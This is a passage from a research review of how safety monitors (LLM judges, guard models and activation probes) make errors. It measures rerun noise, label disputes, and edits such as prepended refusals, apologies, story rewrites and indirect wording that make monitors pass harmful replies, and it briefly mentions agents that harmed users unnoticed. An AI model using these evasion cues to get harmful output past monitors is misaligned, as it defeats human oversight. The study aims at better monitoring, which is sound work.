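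Messing found this pattern in 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. Intervals from a single judge and instruction contained the average across the judges and instructions reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and instruction contained it at least 95% of the time. These percentages measure only how often the intervals contain the panel's average, and the whole panel could still be wrong.

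Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives a similar limit for benchmarks that rank models. As the number of items grows, the reliability of a single judge approaches

σ²(model)/(σ²(model) + σ²(model and judge)),

where the first variance measures real differences between models and the other measures how far judges disagree about particular models. On MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, this limit was 0.798 for a set of six current judges, just below the conventional target of 0.8. No number of items could have closed the gap. The limit depends on the format, however. When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, it rose to 0.986.

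### Reruns of safety judges

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of what AI agents had done, along with a written safety policy. Each judge read each record three times at temperature zero, where a model should in principle always produce the same answer. The researchers then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators had to confirm, and measured how many more verdicts changed:

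| Judge | Pairs of identical runs that disagreed | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |

The two judges that were most consistent across identical runs were among the most sensitive to wording, while neither GPT judge showed a clear effect of wording beyond its usual variation between runs. Consistency across identical runs is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge reacts to things that shouldn't matter.

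These rates also limit how much of the error can come from noise. If a judge gives its less common verdict on an item in a share q of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Since q is at most one half, it lies between half this probability and the full probability. So between 3.4% and 6.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's single verdicts differ from its most common verdict on the same item. Voting over many runs would change only those verdicts, so it could remove at most 6.8 percentage points of error for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

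Disagreement between judges was much larger. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on only 63% of items. Replicate noise from both judges could explain at most about 8 of the 37 points of disagreement, leaving at least 29 points of stable difference. This gap is probably wider than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested a judge that applies content-moderation rules by running it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, at a temperature of 0.1. The judge gave the same decision every time on each case, although its reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half of them. Repeating the question would therefore not have fixed any mistakes it made on these cases.

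Rerun studies can also miss real noise. Anand found that an intermediary service had stored the judges' first answers and returned an identical copy for 99.8% of the repeats, so replicate noise appeared to be zero. (This can't explain the moderation judge's results, because its reasoning changed between runs.) Small samples can also hide noise. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) offer software with a rerun test, but they tried their tests on only ten items from most benchmarks. A judge that changed its verdict on 5% of items would show no changes in a sample of ten about 60% of the time.

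There is less direct evidence for guard models and probes. The closest comparison may be *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tested five fast models that return a choice with a probability. It sent each model the same 50 questions about answer quality twice. Four models made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. For two of the five models, the paper reports that the probability changed by about 0.01 on average and by up to 0.09. A monitor with noise of that size would change its verdict only on items close to its threshold.

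### Noise gathers around close calls

Noise is spread very unevenly across items. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each pair of answers ten times at temperature zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of the same comparison disagreed 4.9% of the time. The verdict never changed on 87.5% of the comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

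Items whose verdicts change between runs also tend to be sensitive to other changes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to look for security flaws in 200 add-on packages for AI agents. The model's verdict changed between runs on 11 packages and between instructions on 18, and seven packages were in both groups. If the two kinds of change had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about one package.

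Misleading features of the text can also cause errors that look random. Suppose a monitor would score a harmful reply at 0.9, but an opening apology lowers the score to 0.5, right at the threshold for flagging it. Small variations between runs then decide whether the monitor catches the reply. A study that reruns the monitor on the same reply would count the misses as noise, even though the apology caused them. Voting across runs wouldn't help much, because the average score would stay near 0.5.

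### A much noisier result

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports far more noise than Messing does. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each scored answers to 29 general questions 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and noise within questions for the other 44.7%. When the judges had to pick the better of two answers, about 14% of verdicts disagreed with the same judge's majority verdict on that pair.

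The 44.7% is a share of the variance in single scores, while Messing's figure of below 0.5% is a share of the variance of an average, so the two aren't comparable. The 44.7% also depends heavily on the questions. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, and the average scores for the two sets were 9.3 and 9.4. The noise within questions had a variance of 0.359, which implies a variance of about 0.44 between questions. If the answers had ranged from terrible to excellent, with a variance of 4 between questions, the same noise would have made up only 8% of the total.

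The judges also ran at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the share of verdicts against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A safety judge running at temperature zero on mostly clear cases would probably be much more consistent than the judges behind the headline figure.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helped, but hard questions needed more runs. On average, a majority of 11 runs matched the judge's 50-run verdict 95% of the time. On the questions where the judges' verdicts varied most, even 50 runs did not reach that level. The test measured agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which might be wrong.

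### Consistently wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how consistently judges gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated, and whether the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.99 for consistency on MT-Bench and 0.98 on JudgeBench. Yet swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. The order of the answers, which has nothing to do with their quality, was consistently affecting some of its verdicts.

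Comparing several judges can reveal errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), eight safety judges (seven language models and a keyword matcher) labeled the same replies and all agreed on only 55.5% of them. If each reply has one correct label, at least one judge was wrong on each of the remaining replies. But the disagreement doesn't show which judges were wrong, and the majority may share a mistake.

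Judges sometimes apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Whether those ratings are errors depends on the policy, and the study had no reference labels to check them against.

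A high rate of matching verdicts can also be misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated replies into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. On the regulated-advice replies, one judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is the level expected from chance. A judge that calls almost everything safe will give matching verdicts nearly every time, even if its verdicts don't depend on what the replies say.

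If all the judges in Messing's study shared a bias, such as rating replies as more harmful when they contain an alarming word, the statistical model would attribute the resulting difference in ratings to the items, just as it would a real difference in harm.

### Reliability coefficients that describe the test

Reliability coefficients from educational testing promise to measure a judge without any reference labels. One of them, KR-20, shows whether the yes-or-no items in a test tend to rank people in the same order. For a checklist of K items,

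KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²),

where pⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy item j and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula contains no term for the judge.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a low KR-20 does not necessarily mean a judge is poor. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers to science questions against lists of ten claims. Zhu had built the answers from known claims, so the correct verdicts were certain. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

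KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Structured errors can also raise it. When Zhu added errors to the correct verdicts independently, at the judge's actual rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. With the judge's real errors, which clustered within answers and questions, it rose to 0.522, because a judge that is too generous to the same answer several times looks consistent.

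Measured against the correct verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that an answer did not contain and rejected only 0.1% of those that it did. Of its 85 errors, 25 were on just five of the 130 checklist lines.

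## Studies that sort a monitor's actual errors by cause

Rerunning a monitor shows which of its errors recur, but not why. The most direct way to find out is to read the errors and sort them by apparent cause.

### The errors of one judge on model replies

The most detailed study of this kind on model outputs is Microsoft's *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026). Trained annotators wrote 1,250 requests, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 replied to each with content filters switched off. People then labelled every request and reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, graded the same texts, making 5,000 decisions about replies (1,250 replies in four categories).

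Human labelers marked only 146 of those 5,000 decisions as harmful. The judge missed 76 of them and caught 70, but gave 20 of those 70 the wrong severity. It also raised 233 false alarms, for a total of 329 errors. Its precision was 70/303, or 0.231, and its recall (the share of harmful items it caught) was 70/146, or 0.479. On requests, the same judge had a precision of 0.820 and a recall of 0.917.

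Two language models sorted the 329 errors using a fixed list of seven patterns. For each error, both models saw the request, the reply, the labels and the judge's explanation, and each picked one main pattern. They agreed on 267 errors (81.2%), and a third model settled the other 62. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.686, which implies that the two models would have agreed on about 40% of the errors by chance.

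| Main pattern | False alarms | Misses | Wrong severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational or explanatory framing | 89 | 63 | 3 | 155 |
| Alarming words in safe text | 143 | 0 | 0 | 143 |
| Borderline severity | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Safety language that hides remaining harm | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Overlap between harm categories | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harm buried in a long reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
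| Other or unclear | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 233 | 76 | 20 | 329 |

Two patterns cover 91% of the errors, but this doesn't show that few of them were random, because the list had no entry for random noise and a model that has to pick a main pattern will usually find one. If 1% of the judge's decisions differed from the ones it would usually make, which is well within the range that Weng and colleagues found for other judges, that would be 50 decisions. Since the judge is usually right, most of those 50 would be errors, and the two models would have assigned them to educational framing or alarming words.

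Some of the results also follow from the list's definitions. The list defines the alarming-words pattern as safe text that mentions something related to harm, so all 143 cases of it had to be false alarms.

The educational pattern is harder to interpret. It covers medical, historical, fictional, analytical and condemnatory writing, and it appears in 63 of the 76 misses but also in 89 false alarms. The false alarms suggest that an educational tone doesn't simply make the judge more lenient, since leniency would cause misses and prevent false alarms. The pattern may instead mark replies on which people and the judge often disagree, in either direction. Hu and colleagues call their codes descriptive rather than causal.

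The counts by harm category don't depend on anyone's reading of causes:

| Category | Share of harmful decisions missed | Share of safe decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 12 of 33 (36%) | 118 of 1,217 (9.7%) |
| Hate | 19 of 37 (51%) | 49 of 1,213 (4.0%) |
| Self-harm | 11 of 18 (61%) | 43 of 1,232 (3.5%) |
| Sexual content | 34 of 58 (59%) | 23 of 1,192 (1.9%) |

The judge was about five times as likely to raise a false alarm about violence as about sexual content. It may have applied a lower threshold for violence than the annotators did. Setting a separate threshold for each category would correct some of this imbalance, regardless of which words or tones triggered the false alarms.

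The mix of errors also depends on the model. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek V3.1 raised about 74 false alarms and missed 99 harmful items. Adding a few labelled examples to the instruction did little to help either model.

### When the label may be the mistake

Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, or cases on which reasonable people differ. For example, the annotators gave a medium severity for violence to a reply explaining how the thumbscrew, a historical torture device, crushed people's fingers. A judge that passed this reply would be counted as missing harm, probably because of educational framing, although many readers would call the reply harmless history. Hu and colleagues also note that the replies labelled as hateful tended to be rebuttals of hateful requests. Of the 141 replies with any harmful label, 95 were at the lowest level above safe.

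The judge's instruction contained Microsoft's public definitions of harm, while the annotators had longer internal guidelines. A verdict could therefore follow the public definitions correctly and still count as an error.

Because harm was rare in the replies, a few wrong labels would make a big difference to the judge's measured performance. If 1% of the 4,854 "safe" labels were wrong and the judge had flagged all of those cases, 49 of its false alarms would be correct detections, and its precision would rise from 23% to 39%.

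Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, looked for disputable labels among their own guard model's errors. They inspected only errors on requests. Some false alarms were real mistakes, such as flagging "Like a gun?" or a question about family gatherings. But the guard also flagged "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which is labeled safe in the benchmark.

The misses also had mixed causes. The guard passed some harmful requests because they were wrapped in long stories or role play. It also passed a request for the driver's license number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional hobbit, which the benchmark had labeled unsafe. Other items labeled unsafe were fragments of conversation such as "Yes, that is the one." The guard missed these because it received only the fragment, while the annotators had seen the whole conversation.

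Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the apparent errors came from mistakes in the labels, but they checked only some of the errors and give no counts. The guard's benchmark scores suggest that trigger words also cause false alarms on replies. It had the best of seven scores on two sets of replies, but the second worst on XSTest, a set built around harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

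*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another guard for requests, reaches a different conclusion about false alarms. It attributes most of the guard's apparent misses to labelling mistakes but counts most of its false alarms as real errors. Both teams were assessing their own guards, so these judgements deserve some caution.

Checking only the cases where a monitor and a label disagree is biased, because it can only make the monitor look better. Suppose a monitor is wrong on 10% of 1,000 items, and the labels are independently wrong on 10%. They will disagree on 180 items, with the monitor wrong on 90 and the label wrong on the other 90. A perfect review of those 180 would put the monitor's error rate at 9% instead of 10%, because it would miss the 10 items where both were wrong.

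The gap is small here because the mistakes are independent, but it would be larger if the monitor had learned the annotators' habits. Zaratiana and colleagues trained their guard on WildGuard's training data and used WildGuard's test set as one of their benchmarks, so the guard could have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

### How much human disagreement can explain

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated evaluator's error rates and the agreement between the people who labelled its test data. The evaluator combines several LLM judges to assess replies to jailbreaks, requests written to get around a model's safeguards. It missed 16.4% of the replies that broke the benchmark's rules and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. The team had tuned it to keep misses low, accepting more false alarms. On different data, the best-balanced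 of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested missed 10.60% of unsafe final replies and flagged 14.76% of safe ones.

Maple and colleagues point out that human disagreement limits how closely any evaluator can match the labels. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies, and their reliability was 0.88 on whether a reply broke the rules. They agreed less on the two scores behind that verdict, with a reliability of 0.54 on whether the reply treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it would help someone carry it out. Reviewers can disagree about these scores and still reach the same verdict, because a reply that gets a top score on either one usually breaks the rules.

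A reliability of 0.88 suggests that human disagreement explains only a modest part of a 37.9% false-alarm rate. But 40 replies is a small sample, and a single person labelled the remaining 819, so we can't tell how many of those labels a second reviewer would have disputed.

The benchmark's own results show that the evaluator's error rates were not fixed. If it had always caught 83.6% of violations and flagged 37.9% of acceptable replies, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of any collection, even one with no violations. But in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of the replies to jailbreaks and 11.08% of the replies to the original requests. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower there, or it missed far more violations.

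The labelled replies came from 12 models and 15 original requests, while the benchmark used 8 models and 264 requests. If every reply were equally likely to be misjudged, the errors would not change like this between collections, so the type of reply probably matters. Maple and colleagues suspect that some of the error varies with a reply's length and format. They also left one type of jailbreak out of the results because of a limitation in the evaluator.

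### What developers report about deployed monitors

Companies that run monitors on live traffic could sort far more errors than any of these studies, but they seem to publish little about those errors. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers, describes a monitor that reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents and can stop a conversation. According to the page, the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The page gives no error rates. An alert names at most a category of concern, so developers would struggle to work out what caused a false one.

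Anthropic also reported an 85% reduction in requests blocked by the biology monitor described earlier, but some of those blocks were presumably correct.

Operators are also more likely to hear about false alarms than about misses. A user whose harmless work gets blocked may complain, while a user who gets harmful help has no reason to report it. A collection of errors based on complaints would therefore contain many false alarms and hardly any misses.

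### Testing a cause on other errors

A cause that researchers identify by reading a set of errors is bound to fit those errors. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives some idea of how well one such cause fits other errors. The study tested an LLM judge that read the record of an AI agent's actions and the agent's final message. The agents worked in a file system or a web browser and caused harm in 66 episodes, of which the judge caught 35 and missed 31.

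The researchers read the judge's explanations for its misses and listed six groups of phrases, most of which excuse the action, for example by calling it routine or saying the user had asked for it. At least one of these phrases appeared in 27 of the 31 explanations. They also searched the explanations for a larger set of 61 misses, using a shorter list of phrases, and only 22 matched.

The fall from 87% to 36% shows that the apparent importance of a cause can depend heavily on which phrases researchers count and which errors they start from. The comparison is not a clean test on new data, because the 61 misses included the original 31 and the two lists of phrases were different. The other 30 misses came from a third set of tasks, in which the harm was often of another kind, such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

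Setia and colleagues also counted the phrases in the judge's correct verdicts:

| What the judge's explanation said | Harms missed (31) | Harms caught (35) | Harmless episodes passed (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment was authorised | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| The agent did as instructed | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| The action was routine | 35% | 0% | 4% |

Unlike the other two excuses, authorisation doesn't distinguish misses from catches, because the judge mentioned it just as often when it caught the harm. Reading only the misses would have made it look like the top cause.

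Even so, these phrases come from the judge's explanation, not from the text it was judging. The excuse may be a result of the verdict, since a judge that passes a suspicious action has to justify it somehow. The judge rarely used these excuses when it correctly passed a harmless episode, but harmless episodes contain less to excuse. The counts also come from a keyword search, and nobody had checked by hand whether the judge relied on the phrases it used.

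Missing information explains the misses equally well. Another version of the judge read the same record but could also inspect the files or the browser, and it caught 27 of the 31 harms that the first version missed. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, but the record showed only that it had saved a card. The excuses also account for 27 of the 31 misses, so most of the misses fit both explanations. A scheme that allows only one main cause per error, like the one Hu and colleagues used, would record only one of the two explanations for each of these misses.

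Hu and colleagues sorted only the errors, so they can't make the comparison that ruled out authorisation. Alarming words were the main pattern in 61% of their judge's false alarms. If 61% of the judge's correct safe decisions also involved such words, the words would not help predict when it raises a false alarm. That share could well be high, because the annotators wrote 68% of the requests to be harmful, and a safe reply to a harmful request often names the harm to refuse or warn against it. Applying the same codes to a random sample of the judge's 4,621 correct safe decisions would show whether alarming words are more common in its false alarms.

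## Experiments that change one feature and keep the harm fixed

To test whether a feature unrelated to harm causes a monitor's errors, researchers take a text the monitor has already judged, change only that feature, and run the monitor again. Reading the errors can suggest a cause, but it can't show that the verdict would have been different without that feature.

### Matched pairs and neutral edits

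The original text and the edited one form a matched pair if they are equally harmful and differ in only one feature. If the monitor flags one and passes the other, one of the verdicts must be wrong, even when the reference label is open to dispute. Matched pairs therefore avoid much of the trouble that labels cause in other studies of errors.

A verdict that changes after researchers edit a feature might have changed on a rerun anyway, so they also need to run the monitor several times on the unedited text. In *Style Over Substance*, the judge DeepSeek-Chat gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of unedited replies over three runs. None of the nine additions tested changed more than 3.5% of its verdicts, so all of those changes could be noise.

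If noise alone changed the verdicts, about as many should move from "unsafe" to "safe" as the other way, because two runs on the same text are interchangeable. But when the same researchers put a refusal in front of 300 harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and only 2 from "safe" to "unsafe".

An edit can also change a monitor's verdict for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested. For example, adding any sentence makes the text longer and shifts the words that follow it. Researchers can control for this with a neutral edit, such as an irrelevant sentence in the same place. If adding a refusal phrase changes 30 verdicts in 100 and adding the irrelevant sentence changes 10, the refusal itself probably accounts for about 20.

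The edit must also leave the harm unchanged. Adding a fixed sentence to a reply keeps every harmful word in place, but a rewrite could remove some of the harm, so people need to label the new version. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and stories. Someone who had not seen the original labels then labeled the rewrites, and the agreement between old and new labels was at least 0.99 for every style.

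Rewriting replies as stories caused the most misses. The share of harmful replies missed rose from 12% to 36% for the classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark, from 50% to 70% for the guard model ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 did not get worse. There were only 50 harmful replies, so the largest increase amounts to 12 replies. The three monitors that missed more also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so the style seems to have lowered their scores for both harmful and harmless replies. Since a rewrite changes vocabulary, sentence length and structure together, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

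### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues tested one feature, the refusal phrase, on nine guard models. They took 282 replies labelled harmful in WildGuardTest, a public test set, and inserted one sentence into each, changing nothing else. The sentence was either one of three common refusals or one of three neutral sentences: an announcement that the requested information follows, a general remark about safety, and a fact about geography.

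Their measure is the detection failure rate,

(1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ F(i, p),

where N is the number of harmful replies, and F(i, p) is 1 if the guard flags reply i but passes the version with phrase p, and 0 otherwise. A reply therefore counts as a failure if any of the three phrases changes the verdict. This gives noise three chances to produce a failure, but the neutral sentences get three chances as well.

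With the sentence at the start of the reply, the rates were as follows (sizes are in billions of parameters):

| Guard | Training data | Refusal | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
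| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The failure rate's denominator, N, includes replies that the guard missed before any edit. WildGuard initially flagged 67.4% of the harmful replies, so its failure rate could not have exceeded 67.4%. Its actual rate was 37.7%, which means the refusals undid more than half of its correct detections. One apologetic phrase accounted for all of these failures, and the other two phrases added no more.

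In the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals caused failures on only about six more replies than neutral sentences did, a difference of about two percentage points. The weakness is clear in WildGuard, both versions of GuardReasoner and the small Llama Guard, but these results contain little evidence of it in the other guards.

Refusals at the end of a reply also caused failures. On a different test set, Aegis2 Test, they made WildGuard fail on 59.4% of harmful replies and the small Llama Guard fail on 39.1%, which was four fifths of the replies Llama Guard had caught without them. However, the paper reports results for neutral sentences only at the start of replies in WildGuardTest, so any extra sentence at the end might have caused some of these failures.

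Small guards were usually more vulnerable than large ones. Feng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard at three positions in each of two test sets. The smaller version had the higher failure rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The average difference for each model family was between 6.3 and 7.5 percentage points.

WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal and not just to individual words. A fragment of the refusal phrase that expressed no refusal caused no failures. An apology alone caused failures on 7.1% of replies, an apology with an unfinished refusal on 16.0%, and the complete phrase on 37.7%. Mistaking the whole reply for a refusal does not explain all the failures. WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether the model refused, and in 38% of the cases where a phrase changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict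 did not switch from "complied" to "refused".

### The labels in the training data

To see where the guards might have learned this, Feng and colleagues counted the labels in two training datasets. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful requests:

| | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliant replies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

A monitor that ignored the content of these replies and called every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful would be right 89% of the time. The same rule would be right 93% of the time in GR-Train, since only 114 of the 19,750 refusals there are labeled harmful. Both figures are close to the 95% agreement of the misleading cue in the two-cue monitor described earlier.

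The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that refuse outright, offer other help, explain the danger or steer the conversation elsewhere. The two guards trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it had failure rates within 1.4 points of their neutral rates.

This pattern fits the idea that the guards learned the shortcut from their data, but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in size, underlying model and training method, and the study did not train the same model on each kind of data. The explanation is also incomplete. A guard can learn from varied safe replies that a reply without a refusal can be harmless, but not that a reply with a refusal can be harmful, which is what the edited replies test. Perhaps a guard that has to recognise several kinds of safe reply depends less on any one of them.

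The zero in the table counts labels, not phrases, so some harmful replies in WildGuardMix may still contain refusal phrases. For example, an annotator could reasonably label a reply as compliant if it apologises and then complies.

### Noise and bias in the same judges

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested the same 11 LLM judges on both edits and reruns, which makes the two easier to compare. The judges are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the exact results are now mostly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. The judges read 2,303 pairs of replies on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and said which reply was safer or declared a tie.

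In one test, a judge compared a reply with a copy that had an apology added at the start. The harmful content was the same, so the right answer was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the apologetic copy won minus the percentage that the original won. In another test, closer to normal use, the researchers added the apology to every reply from one of two competing models and measured how far that model's win rate moved. They also repeated the unedited comparisons at temperature zero.

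| Judge | Votes changed on rerun | Win-rate change on rerun | Win-rate shift from apology | Net preference for apology in ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 0.5 points | +15 points | +97 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 0.6 points | +13 points | +83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.0 points | +10 points | +67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 0.1 points | +12 points | +48 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 0.2 points | +1 point | −2 |
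| Command R | 1.6% | 0.6 points | −8 points | −49 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the least consistent of the 11 judges, but its changed votes mostly cancelled out and moved the win rate by half a point, while an apology moved it by 15 points. Llama 3 8B rarely changed a vote but was still strongly biased.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute part of the variation between reruns to servers processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic from run to run. This can change a vote only when the judge rates the two replies almost equally, while an apology can overturn much clearer preferences.

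The paper's headline figure is that apologies can skew preferences by up to 98%, though its detailed results give 97%. The figure comes from the tie test, where the two replies are identical except for the apology, so a judge has nothing else to separate them by. It overstates the effect in ordinary use, where replies also differ in other ways. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because a closing offer of further help moved win rates by at most 2 points, though the study did not test a purely neutral sentence.

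A model's agreement with human labels did not show how much apologies biased it. Command R Plus was barely affected by apologies but agreed with human labels on 62% of pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Newer judges vary widely in how much each addition affects them. In *Style Over Substance*, an opening refusal changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A false claim that the text was for a university course changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. For a 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, no addition changed more than 1.2%, which is within that guard's noise.

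The researchers then scored some of the edited replies three times each. Taking the majority verdict reduced GPT-4o-mini's error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of the errors were systematic. The refusal also made its verdicts less consistent, raising the share of replies with mixed verdicts from 0.5% to 10.0%. The phrase apparently moved some replies close to the judge's threshold, where noise decides the verdict, and others well past it. Llama Guard 4 almost never gave mixed verdicts. The claim about a university course made it pass 11.9% of the replies on all three runs.

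The effects were concentrated in certain subjects. The refusal changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware. Llama Guard 4's errors also clustered on disinformation and privacy, and none were on malware. Perhaps an added sentence has less influence when the harmful part of the reply is code.

Arguably, a reply that claims an educational purpose or announces a refusal no longer makes the same statement as before. Additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising remarks, had much smaller effects, changing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other language model's. Some also improved detection, such as a moralising ending that led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies it had previously missed.

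A judge's instructions also affect its errors. The opening refusal changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, but only 1.7% when its instructions were to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content.

### Blunt and indirect requests

Monitors that read requests can be sensitive to how openly a request states its aim. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Sripad Karne tested this with three versions of each of the 647 harmful requests mentioned earlier. The indirect version implies the aim, for example through a hypothetical question. The direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version uses charged language or declares bad intent. One of the three was the original request, and a language model wrote the other two.

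Karne set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests, then kept it there. The target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, got eight attempts at each version and counted as answering if it complied at least once. It answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The table gives the share of requests that each monitor flagged:

| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Indirect, model answered | Indirect, model refused |
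|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% | 63% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 21% | 67% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 22% | 71% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 24% | 66% |

The linear probe, the attention probe and Latent Guard all use the target model's activations, and all three were as sensitive to wording as the text guards. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests.

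Length doesn't explain the trend. Every monitor flagged more requests at each step from indirect to direct to blunt, but the median length fell from 46 tokens to 20 and then rose to 32.

Only the comparison between wordings uses matched pairs. The last two columns compare different requests, so the gap could arise because the model answers milder requests, which the monitors rightly flag less often. To check this, Karne split the requests into eight harm categories. In every category, the four text guards taken together caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because requests can still differ in severity within a category.

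### Whether a softer request is a milder one

A similar objection applies to the matched pairs. An indirect request may actually be milder, in which case the model and the monitors would be right to treat it more leniently.

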